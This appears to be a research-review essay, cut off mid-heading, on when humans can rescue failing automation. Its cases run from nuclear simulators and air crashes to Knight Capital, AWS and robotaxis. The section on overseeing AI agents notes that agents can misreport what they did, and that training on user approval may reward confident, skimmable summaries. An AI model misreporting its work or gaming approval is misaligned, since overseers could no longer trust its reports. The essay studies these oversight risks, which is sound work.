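Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that such results applied to professionals in complex workplaces. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, trace their "disillusionment" to simulator studies at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, part of a published exchange that same year, they asked why designers still got their guidance from a model whose predictions were so questionable.

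Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack model on data from a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Expert operators ran test procedures on a plant's pressure-relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. During the procedures, a valve failed to close. More automation did not significantly worsen the operators' handling of the failure, and their measured awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

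Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most damaging is that the study tested a failed valve rather than failed automation. The computer assistant kept working, and a working assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve. The awareness test asked operators which readings were important, but in an emergency they need to know what those readings currently are. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. With only eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning had also discounted the operators' own ratings, which suggested that operators felt further out of the loop as automation increased.

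Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators in realistic settings. They called the question open, and it still is. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of the ways automation can fail. Critics objected that the classification neglected the many barriers that keep a failure from becoming an accident, and they repeated the complaints about the earlier experiment.

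The objection about the valve seems right for human takeover, because a human backup is there for when the automation itself fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's data are instead about whether automation makes people worse at handling faults in the equipment around it.

The two sides also studied people with very different amounts of skill. Students in a laboratory have little skill to lose, so their difficulties after a breakdown come mainly from missing context. Licensed operators know their plant and practise regularly in simulators, as Bainbridge recommended. If she is right, we would expect them to cope better, so the Halden result is only weak evidence against her. It would be stronger evidence if operators who had never run a plant by hand did equally well.

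Bainbridge reported mixed evidence. In one study she cites, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator they performed better with an autopilot. In another, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think.

### Overseeing AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. It argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them. Users approve one request after another and gradually stop reading them closely. They also do less of the work themselves, so they become worse at recognising when the agent has done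 it badly.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a further problem that Bainbridge's chemical plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would further weaken the next round of oversight.

Some of the evidence comes from measurements of people using AI, though seldom AI agents. The most direct evidence of lost skill is a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Doctors who had become used to AI that highlights suspicious growths found growths in about 22% of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28% before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period may explain the drop. Another study recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people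 who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not test whether they became worse at supervising one.

The evidence on agents themselves is more limited. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that experienced software developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. The study shows how people oversee agents, but not that they get worse at it over time. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on personal accounts from users who found the work stultifying.

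The central claim, that months of overseeing agents make people worse overseers, is mostly extrapolated from Bainbridge, experiments like Endsley and Kiris's, and research on bored drone operators. Mitchell and colleagues present no measurements of the same people before and after a long period of supervising agents. They describe the training feedback loop as a possibility.

The comparison with pilots is imperfect. A reviewer can often pause an agent and read its code for an hour, which no pilot can do in a stall. But the reviewer may have far more to read than a pilot, and an agent can misreport what it did.

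Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. Agents and search engines do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that people will fail to adapt, and only long-term measurements could settle whether they will.

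Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better explanations and records will solve the problem, and several of their proposals are tools of this kind. But explanations can be wrong, people rarely read them in detail, and no display can cure the fatigue of a long session. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also want employers to rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the work without AI.

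Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the third view, that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on users' preferences can't produce it if those users prefer fluent and agreeable answers. The second argument is a good objection to relying on users' approval, but it has less force against training methods that check an agent's work in other ways.

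One of their proposals could provide the missing measurements. Employers would plant known errors in an agent's output and record how many each reviewer catches, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. But some loss of trust might be useful when reviewers approve almost everything.

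## When have people rescued failing automation?

People who supervise automation sometimes save systems that would otherwise have failed, even though they lose skill and awareness in that role. Researchers in *resilience engineering*, who study how systems cope with surprises, think such rescues are far more common than accident reports suggest. They also make the strongest case for keeping people as the fallback.

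### The case for people

David Woods helped found the field in the early 2000s, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and other NASA accidents, according to Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021). He starts from the fact that every system has limits. Designers have finite time and money, so they prepare a system for a limited range of situations, and the world keeps changing after they finish. Eventually, something happens outside that range. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) calls this a "model surprise". The designers may have estimated every probability correctly and still left the event out of their model of the world.

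A *brittle* system collapses when that happens. Woods calls the opposite quality *graceful extensibility*, which Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains as a system's ability to change itself to deal with a new situation. Woods's slides for the FAA (2022) distinguish this from robustness, the ability to handle disturbances that designers have already modelled well. Each additional programmed response makes a system more robust, but there will always be events that nobody has programmed for.

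Woods and Nolan (2021), in *You've Lost That Process Feeling*, conclude that only people can detect, analyse and fix novel problems. In a lecture published by IEEE CSS, a society of control engineers, Woods adds that systems are more brittle than their owners realise, and that people prevent some failures by continually making up for the systems' shortcomings. If so, a system's good safety record is partly due to the people around it, and an engineer who removes them because the record is good may end up with a much less safe system.

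The word "only" applies to the machines of 2021, and nothing in the argument rules out a machine that can improvise. Woods wants engineers to build systems with more graceful extensibility. He also accepts that any one person's understanding of a system rapidly becomes less accurate as the system becomes more complex, which he and Nolan call "Woods' Theorem." A rescue may therefore need several people who each understand a different part.

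### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. A turbine disc in one of its four engines burst, and the fragments pierced the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), by Australia's transport accident investigators, gives the sequence:

| Hours and minutes after the burst | What happened |
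|---|---|
| 0:00 | The crew hear two bangs at about 7,000 feet. The captain levels off, finds that the automatic thrust has stopped working, and pulls the thrust levers back by hand. |
| 0:01 | The crew make an urgent call to air traffic control. |
| The next few minutes | They shut down the engine and decide to circle near the airport. |
| About 50 minutes in all | They work through the procedures for a flood of alerts. |
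| After that | They calculate the landing distance and test how the aircraft handles. |
| 1:46 | The aircraft lands and stops about 150 metres from the end of the runway. |
| 4:52 | Firefighters stop a second engine, which the crew could not switch off, by pumping foam into it. |

The crew chose to circle because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, and they kept reviewing that choice. The autopilot still worked, so the captain could let it do most of the flying. By chance, there were five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because a check captain was in training and another was supervising him. The five together had more than 72,000 flying hours.

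Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, count 137 alerts on the main display. The crew did not follow every procedure that came with the alerts. For instance, they stopped transferring fuel between tanks because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. One pilot went into the cabin to look at the wing, and a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out that the seat-back screens showed fuel leaking from it.

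At first the landing software returned no result, because the pilots had entered the maximum permitted landing weight along with nine failed systems. At that weight, the software added a safety margin for each failure. When they entered the real weight, 41 tonnes higher, the software added the margin only once and calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres of runway left. ATSB reports that Airbus later estimated that full braking would have left 1,700 metres, so the landing was less risky than the crew had reason to believe.

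The ATSB credits the crew with following standard procedures, although people often tell this story as a triumph of improvisation. Sarter and colleagues identify some improvisation, such as setting two engines to balance each other and controlling speed with a third. But the crew succeeded mostly because they were experienced and had time to decide which rules still made sense. The designers also deserve some credit, since simulator tests showed that the damaged aircraft had enough redundancy left to fly safely.

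Qantas 32 is weaker evidence about taking over from failed automation than its fame suggests, because the autopilot kept working. Sarter and colleagues describe an earlier accident that fits better. In 2008, a faulty sensor unit on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent wrong data to the flight computers, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain took manual control, but a software defect still made the computers push the nose down, and the aircraft dropped 650 feet. The pilots returned to their altitude within 20 seconds, and recovered again from a smaller drop less than three minutes later. They landed safely, but 12 people were seriously injured because the harm happened too quickly for the crew to prevent it.

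### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares. In the summer of 2012 it installed new code on the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old program called Power Peg, and a marker on the new orders happened to switch it on. Power Peg used to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had since moved the function that kept count and never retested the program.

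*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened on 1 August. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 | An internal system sends staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server begins sending orders without stopping. Senior staff see large positions building up in one account. |
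| The next 45 minutes | Staff search for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then start running Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 | The unwanted orders stop. |

The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The seven servers were working properly because they had the new code, but removing it was a reasonable guess, since the latest change is often what broke a system. The staff also had poor information, because Knight's monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the trading limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions appeared in an account that collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the positions came from.

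Knight's technology staff could have stopped the losses without knowing the cause by disconnecting the system from the market, but the SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do that. Without a rule, they had good reason to hesitate, because disconnecting a healthy system would have held up customers' orders for nothing. They therefore tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading and losing money.

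### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. One of its services, the database DynamoDB, uses automation to maintain the DNS records that tell other computers where to connect. Three copies of a program update these records, so the service can survive losing any one copy.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the copies interfered with each other. One was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its update was newer than the existing records, but by the time it wrote the update, another copy had applied a much newer one, so the slow copy replaced new records with old ones. The other copy was meanwhile deleting outdated updates, including the one the slow copy had just applied. That deletion emptied the main DNS record and left the system in a state in which no copy could apply another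 update.

| Hours and minutes after the failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The record goes blank at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and computers can no longer connect to DynamoDB. |
| 0:50 | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source. |
| 1:27 | Temporary fixes bring back some internal services and important repair tools. |
| 2:37 | Engineers finish restoring the records. A separate system that manages AWS's physical servers now fails under its backlog. |
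| 4:26 | After trying several other remedies, engineers limit incoming work and restart parts of that system. |
| 5:40 | The system is managing all its servers again, but a network backlog is building up. |
| 9:48 | Engineers turn off an automatic safeguard that has been removing healthy equipment from service. |
| 14:02 | Customers can start new virtual servers normally again. |

The engineers repaired the DNS records by hand in under three hours, but they took longer to understand the problem with the server-management system. That system had to renew a *lease*, a kind of regular check-in, with each physical server before it could start anything new there. So many leases had expired that new ones ran out before the system finished processing them, which added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so its engineers worked carefully to avoid causing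 more trouble. They eventually found that restarting machines cleared the queues.

People rescued the system by repairing the automation's records, which it could not repair itself, but the rescue was slow and costly for AWS's customers. Afterwards, AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect. This account comes from AWS, and it doesn't describe the remedies that failed or how close any of them came to making things worse.

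### What the rescuers had

| | Qantas 32 | Knight Capital | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable state | The aircraft could circle | None while the system was trading | Virtual servers already running stayed up |
| Time | Nearly two hours | About $10 million lost per minute | Many hours, at a cost to customers |
| Information | Too many alerts, but also procedures and a view of the wing | Ignored emails and a slow monitor | A correct diagnosis in 50 minutes |
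| Controls | Damaged but sufficient | No guidance on when to disconnect | Some tools broken at first |
| People | Five pilots | A technology team without an incident plan | Several engineering teams |

The stable state probably matters most, because it helps provide the rest. While the Qantas aircraft circled, a pilot could leave his seat to inspect the wing. The AWS engineers had time to repair their tools before they repaired the service. Knight's staff could have created a stable state by disconnecting the system, and they might then have had all day to find the fault. The crew of Air France 447 had working controls and plenty of altitude, but they never steadied the aircraft enough to give themselves time to think.

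A crew needs working controls as well as time and knowledge. After the A380 landed, its crew had time, expert advice by telephone and a clear understanding of what they wanted to do, but they couldn't stop a second engine because the damage had cut off their means of doing so.

Three cases chosen because they are well documented can't establish what rescues require. Sarter and colleagues compared five flights that lost power from both engines, which is a slightly better test. Everyone survived on three of them, while 16 of 39 people died on Tuninter flight 1153 and 43 of 58 on TransAsia flight 235. Extra time doesn't explain the difference, because one of the successful crews lost its engines at about 3,000 feet, while the Tuninter crew lost theirs above 20,000 feet with an airport in range.

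Information and communication explain more of the difference between the crews that succeeded and those that failed. The Tuninter aircraft had the wrong model of fuel gauge, which showed fuel in empty tanks, and the crew had to repeat requests to a controller who struggled with English. On the TransAsia flight, one engine failed and the pilots mistakenly shut down the other. The three successful crews communicated well with each other and with controllers. But five flights is a small sample, and people judging how well a crew communicated already know whether it crashed, which may bias their judgment.

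Some rescues have depended on extra experts whose presence designers can't count on. Sarter and colleagues studied 14 accidents in which pilots prevented a worse outcome, and in half of them the crew needed help from additional pilots who happened to be on board. On United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, for example, an off-duty captain helped steer the aircraft by varying the power of its two remaining engines. The flight's captain later named luck as the most important factor.

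Smaller crews may also notice less. In a simulator experiment that Sarter and colleagues cite, 67% of two-pilot crews spotted a warning that their speed readings disagreed before louder alarms began, compared with 33% of pilots flying alone.

### Rescues that nobody counts

Investigators write hundreds of pages about a crash, but usually nothing about a flight on which a pilot noticed a fault and dealt with it. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, compare this to a problem from the Second World War, when military analysts mapped the bullet holes in returning bombers and proposed armouring the places with the most. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that they should armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Safety researchers have the reverse problem, because they study the crashes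 and learn little from the aircraft that return.

Records of successful adjustments are incomplete partly because some pilots and controllers don't report them. They told Holbrook and colleagues that they regard such adjustments as part of the job. Airlines send trained observers on ordinary flights, but the observers classify threats and errors in detail and record what the crew did well only as free text.

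Studies have implicated human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and in 2016 Uber used similar evidence to argue that air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible. The figure alone can't support that conclusion, because it leaves out the accidents that people prevented. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, warn that designs meant to protect a system from human error can also remove people's ability to intervene.

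The best-known attempt to count pilots' interventions alongside accidents is a thought exercise in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024). From 2007 to 2016, about 629,000 jet flights ended safely for each accident. Observers had found that pilots intervene to manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which makes roughly 125,800 interventions per accident. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, dividing by 0.8 gives about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error.

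ALPA is a pilots' union with an interest in keeping pilots in cockpits. Its number measures interventions, not accidents prevented, and many malfunctions are minor. The comparison between interventions and errors is also uneven, because it includes interventions on every safe flight but errors only on flights that had an accident.

Still, even if only one in 157,000 of the interventions prevented an accident, pilots would have prevented about as many accidents as their errors contributed to. If one in 1,000 did, they would have prevented 157 times as many. Nobody knows the true share. A designer deciding whether to keep the pilot would also need to know how many of those malfunctions a machine could have handled just as well.

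## Can an automated system stop itself safely?

The simplest way for a machine to respond to its own malfunction is to stop. *Safe halting* means bringing a system to a safe state without first understanding the failure. A household fuse does this by melting when the current gets too high, whether the cause is a faulty kettle, a nail through a cable or too many heaters. The household can then find the cause without hurrying.

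### A test instead of a diagnosis

The trigger for a safe halt is usually a comparison between a measurement and a limit. This test is fast and can catch unforeseen failures, as long as they push the measured quantity past the limit.

Knight Capital had a suitable limit but didn't use it. According to the SEC's order, the account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure. After 45 minutes, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At that average rate, it would have passed the limit in about a second. A program could have enforced the limit without any information about Power Peg.

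A successful halt also stops the harm from growing, so the diagnosis can follow at a human pace.

A test this simple can't distinguish a real failure from an unusual but harmless day, so it will sometimes halt the system unnecessarily. It will also miss any failure that leaves the measured quantity within its limit.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. That September, a report by the SEC and the futures regulator (the CFTC) traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

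| Eastern time, pm | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aims for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute and ignores price. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed traders, who have been buying, start to sell as well. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed traders pass contracts back and forth among themselves. The price falls another 1.7%. |
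| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then begins to rise. |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are trading at sensible prices again. |

The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. Much of that volume was high-speed traders reselling the same contracts to each other, so the program sold faster as real buyers disappeared.

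Many investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. The exchange's software checked only whether carrying out those orders would drive the price beyond a fixed range, and paused trading because it would have. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the E-mini reopened at about 1,056 points and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

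We can't tell from one recovery whether the pause caused it, because bargain hunters might have arrived anyway. But according to the official report, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause. Individual shares, which had no comparable pause, continued to trade at absurd prices after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, some at a penny.

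Those absurd prices arose because safe halts at many firms had together removed most of the buyers from the market. These firms normally stand ready to buy and sell shares, but each had a halt of its own that protected it by suspending its trading programs when prices moved too sharply.

Nobody diagnosed the crash during the five-second pause, and the regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. The pause seems to have worked mainly by giving other orders time to arrive. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the regulators thought it had worked well but might be too short after major news. Longer halts give people time to think. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a current rule that pauses trading for two minutes outside US trading hours if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit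 Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records that halts across the whole US stock market, which can last 15 minutes, occurred four times in March 2020.

A badly chosen limit can do harm, though. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

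### When is stopped safe?

An automated system can stop itself safely only if a safe state exists, it can reach that state with the parts that still work, and the state remains safe until people have resolved the problem.

Some systems meet the first condition easily. Stopping a long computation, such as an AI training run, usually loses only time and money. An aircraft at cruising altitude cannot stop safely, because it needs to keep moving to stay up, and the nearest runway where it could stop may be an hour away.

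Engineers often meet the second condition by making the stop independent of whatever might fail. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods, which drop into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds.

The third condition is the hardest for a reactor. Splitting atoms leaves radioactive fragments that keep giving off heat as they decay, and nothing can stop the decay. Immediately after shutdown, the heat is about 6 or 7% of full power. It falls to between 1 and 1.5% after an hour and about half a percent after a day. As a rough rule, it declines with the fifth root of time, so it halves each time the time since shutdown grows 32-fold. For a reactor with 2,400 megawatts of heat output, half a percent is 12 megawatts, enough to boil away about 19 tonnes of water an hour.

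The three operating reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan shut down automatically and successfully when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, using stored pressure to drive their control rods in from below. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, but diesel generators started and kept the cooling equipment running. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, along with switchgear and some of the batteries. Fuel in reactor 1 began to melt that evening. Cooling systems that ran on reactor steam delayed meltdowns in the other two by two or three days.

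The operators therefore still had limited time to act, only a few hours in reactor 1. They also had little information, because the instruments had lost power. Managers in the plant's emergency centre believed for much of the evening that a backup condenser was cooling reactor 1, although it had practically stopped working.

Some newer systems are designed to stay safely stopped for longer without help. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to remain cool for 72 hours without electrical power or operator action, using gravity, evaporation and water stored above the core. People still have to refill the water within that time.

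### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without a person's help. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE's J3016 standard requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so despite the name, the remaining risk needn't be minimal in any objective sense. Stopping on a hard shoulder would qualify, but stopping in a live traffic lane might too.

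The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4. His reasoning is persuasive. If a stopped car is safe only once someone answers its request for help, that person is still part of the fallback, even if she is in another country.

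Two robotaxi failures in San Francisco show the difficulty of stopping safely. In one, a car moved when it should have stayed where it was, and in the other, cars didn't move when they should have.

### The Cruise pull-over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was crossing a junction next to a Nissan with a human driver. There was nobody in the robotaxi. Koopman reconstructed what happened from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

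| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the neighbouring lane. |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. Immediate braking would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h. Its software registers a side impact. |
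| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her along. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving. |
| 5.8 | A wheel slips against her legs, which triggers a fault mode that slows the car down. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres. |

She survived with severe injuries. The car had been in about the safest state still available for a twentieth of a second before leaving that state to reach its minimal risk condition at the side of the road.

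The software was supposed to make an emergency stop after some collisions and clear the lane after others. According to Carrier Management (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The software had to diagnose the collision to choose between the two kinds of stop, but safe halting is meant to avoid the need for a diagnosis.

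The car stopped dragging the person when a much cruder test detected that a wheel was slipping. The software had still not recognised that someone was under the car. Without that test, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars so quick to pull over because the city had criticised them for blocking traffic. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision before moving again. In this case staff connected within five seconds, so the wait would have been short.

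He also argues that a safety supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging. People who supervise automation often react late, but this supervisor would have seen the Nissan hit the woman almost three seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and would have felt the second impact. The supervisor would probably have had a foot on the brake by the time the car tried to move off. Exponent reached a similar conclusion about an attentive human driver.

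California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. It accused the company of failing to disclose the second movement, according to an investigation report released by Cruise (2024).

### The Waymo blackout

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, relies on remote staff differently. When a car's software can't determine with enough confidence how to proceed, it sends them a request. An assistant responds with advice, usually while the car waits, but doesn't drive it.

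On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software would sometimes ask a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

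According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director testified that the cars coped well at first, but that requests overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening.

Accounts differ on how many cars stopped. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) describes nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, instead reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The count of stoppages is more plausible, because one car can stop several times. Waymo said in a filing with the state regulator that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

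SFCTA reports that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to park.

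The 7,000 crossings are evidence that the software could usually handle a dark signal, but Waymo has not published how many a person confirmed first. The company says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. Waiting a few seconds for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, but it becomes a hazard when hundreds of cars are waiting for the same people.

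### A thousand cars and twenty assistants

This can happen suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 20 assistants, and that each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Together the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car drives for two hours between requests. That produces about 8 requests a minute, so the assistants are idle most of the time. If the cars' requests are independent, the number per minute will typically vary by about 3 either way, and 40 requests in a minute would practically never occur.

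A blackout makes every car need help for the same reason at the same time. If the cars now drive for only 20 minutes between requests, 1,000 moving cars would send 50 requests a minute, and the queue grows. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. The queue settles when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer. With *W* cars stopped, that happens when

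(1,000 − *W*) / 20 = 40

which gives *W* = 200. Since 40 cars leave the queue each minute, each car waits about five minutes.

| Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 | 30 seconds |
| 40 minutes | 12 | 30 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

Tripling the rate of requests, from the first row to the second, doesn't change how long a car waits, but then doubling it makes the wait ten times as long. A company that watched only its waiting times would have had almost no warning of this increase.

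If gridlock makes each request take a minute instead of 30 seconds, the figures in the bottom row rise to 800 stopped cars and a 40-minute wait. Smith describes two ways this might happen. A system that sorts and assigns requests badly can lengthen delays well beyond what the shortage of staff would cause. Some robotaxis in the blackout were also blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first.

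Real staffing is hard to compare with this example. Waymo (2026) had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often theirs did, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

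The same event can also cut the cars off from the assistants. Several experts first suspected that the blackout had knocked out the mobile network the cars relied on. Waymo blamed the backlog instead, but an earthquake could easily cause both a backlog and a network outage.

### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Both criticisms seem fair, because Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals but not for so many across a city at once.

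Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now inform all its cars of a regional outage, so that they cross dark junctions without sending a request. This moves the fleet back towards the top row of the table and helps far more than hiring could, since doubling the assistants to 40 would still leave 200 cars stopped in the worst case. The risk is that the cars now cross without a check that Waymo once thought worthwhile.

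Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had trained its hotline staff, improved its staffing for large incidents and begun sorting problems by urgency. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many extra people it had hired. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company also declined to commit to linking its software to the city's warnings about areas to avoid. From July 2026, state law gives companies 30 seconds to connect emergency workers to a person.

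Telling cars about power cuts doesn't help when something else strands them. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A stopped car whose battery runs out becomes an obstacle that no remote assistant can move. During a storm on 18 November, a Waymo halted in front of floodwater, which is plainly right for a single car, but it blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026).

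Waymo paused its San Francisco service that day, after cars were already stuck. Before the next storms, it suspended the whole service from 4 am on 23 November, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. This is also a safe halt, triggered by a weather forecast. It leaves passengers without a ride, possibly for a storm that turns out to be mild, but the cars can still reach their depots, where they can wait as long as necessary without blocking anyone.

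## Can it continue at reduced capacity or repair itself?

An aircraft over the Atlantic has nowhere to stop, so after a fault it has to keep flying with whatever still works. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-controlled machines, points out that an immediate stop can also be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

*Graceful degradation* means continuing with fewer functions or lower performance instead of failing completely. An airliner that loses one of its two engines climbs poorly and has to fly lower, but it can still reach an airport. A *fail-operational* system has enough redundancy to finish its task after a fault. For example, several flight computers might do the same calculation so that the others can carry on if one breaks. Graceful degradation differs from Woods's graceful extensibility because designers plan the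 reduced modes in advance.

Three computers can outvote a faulty one. With only two, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which. If each of the three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on about 3 flights in a million. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables all three, such as a shared power supply, all three will fail together on 50 flights in a million. The robot survey lists software, communication, calibration and power as things that redundant parts may share, and adding a fourth computer would not prevent failures from any of these shared causes.

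A degraded mode can also make people's work harder. When the speed readings on Air France 447 disagreed, the computers kept the controls working but removed the protection against stalling at the same moment that two surprised pilots had to start flying by hand.

### The Simplex architecture

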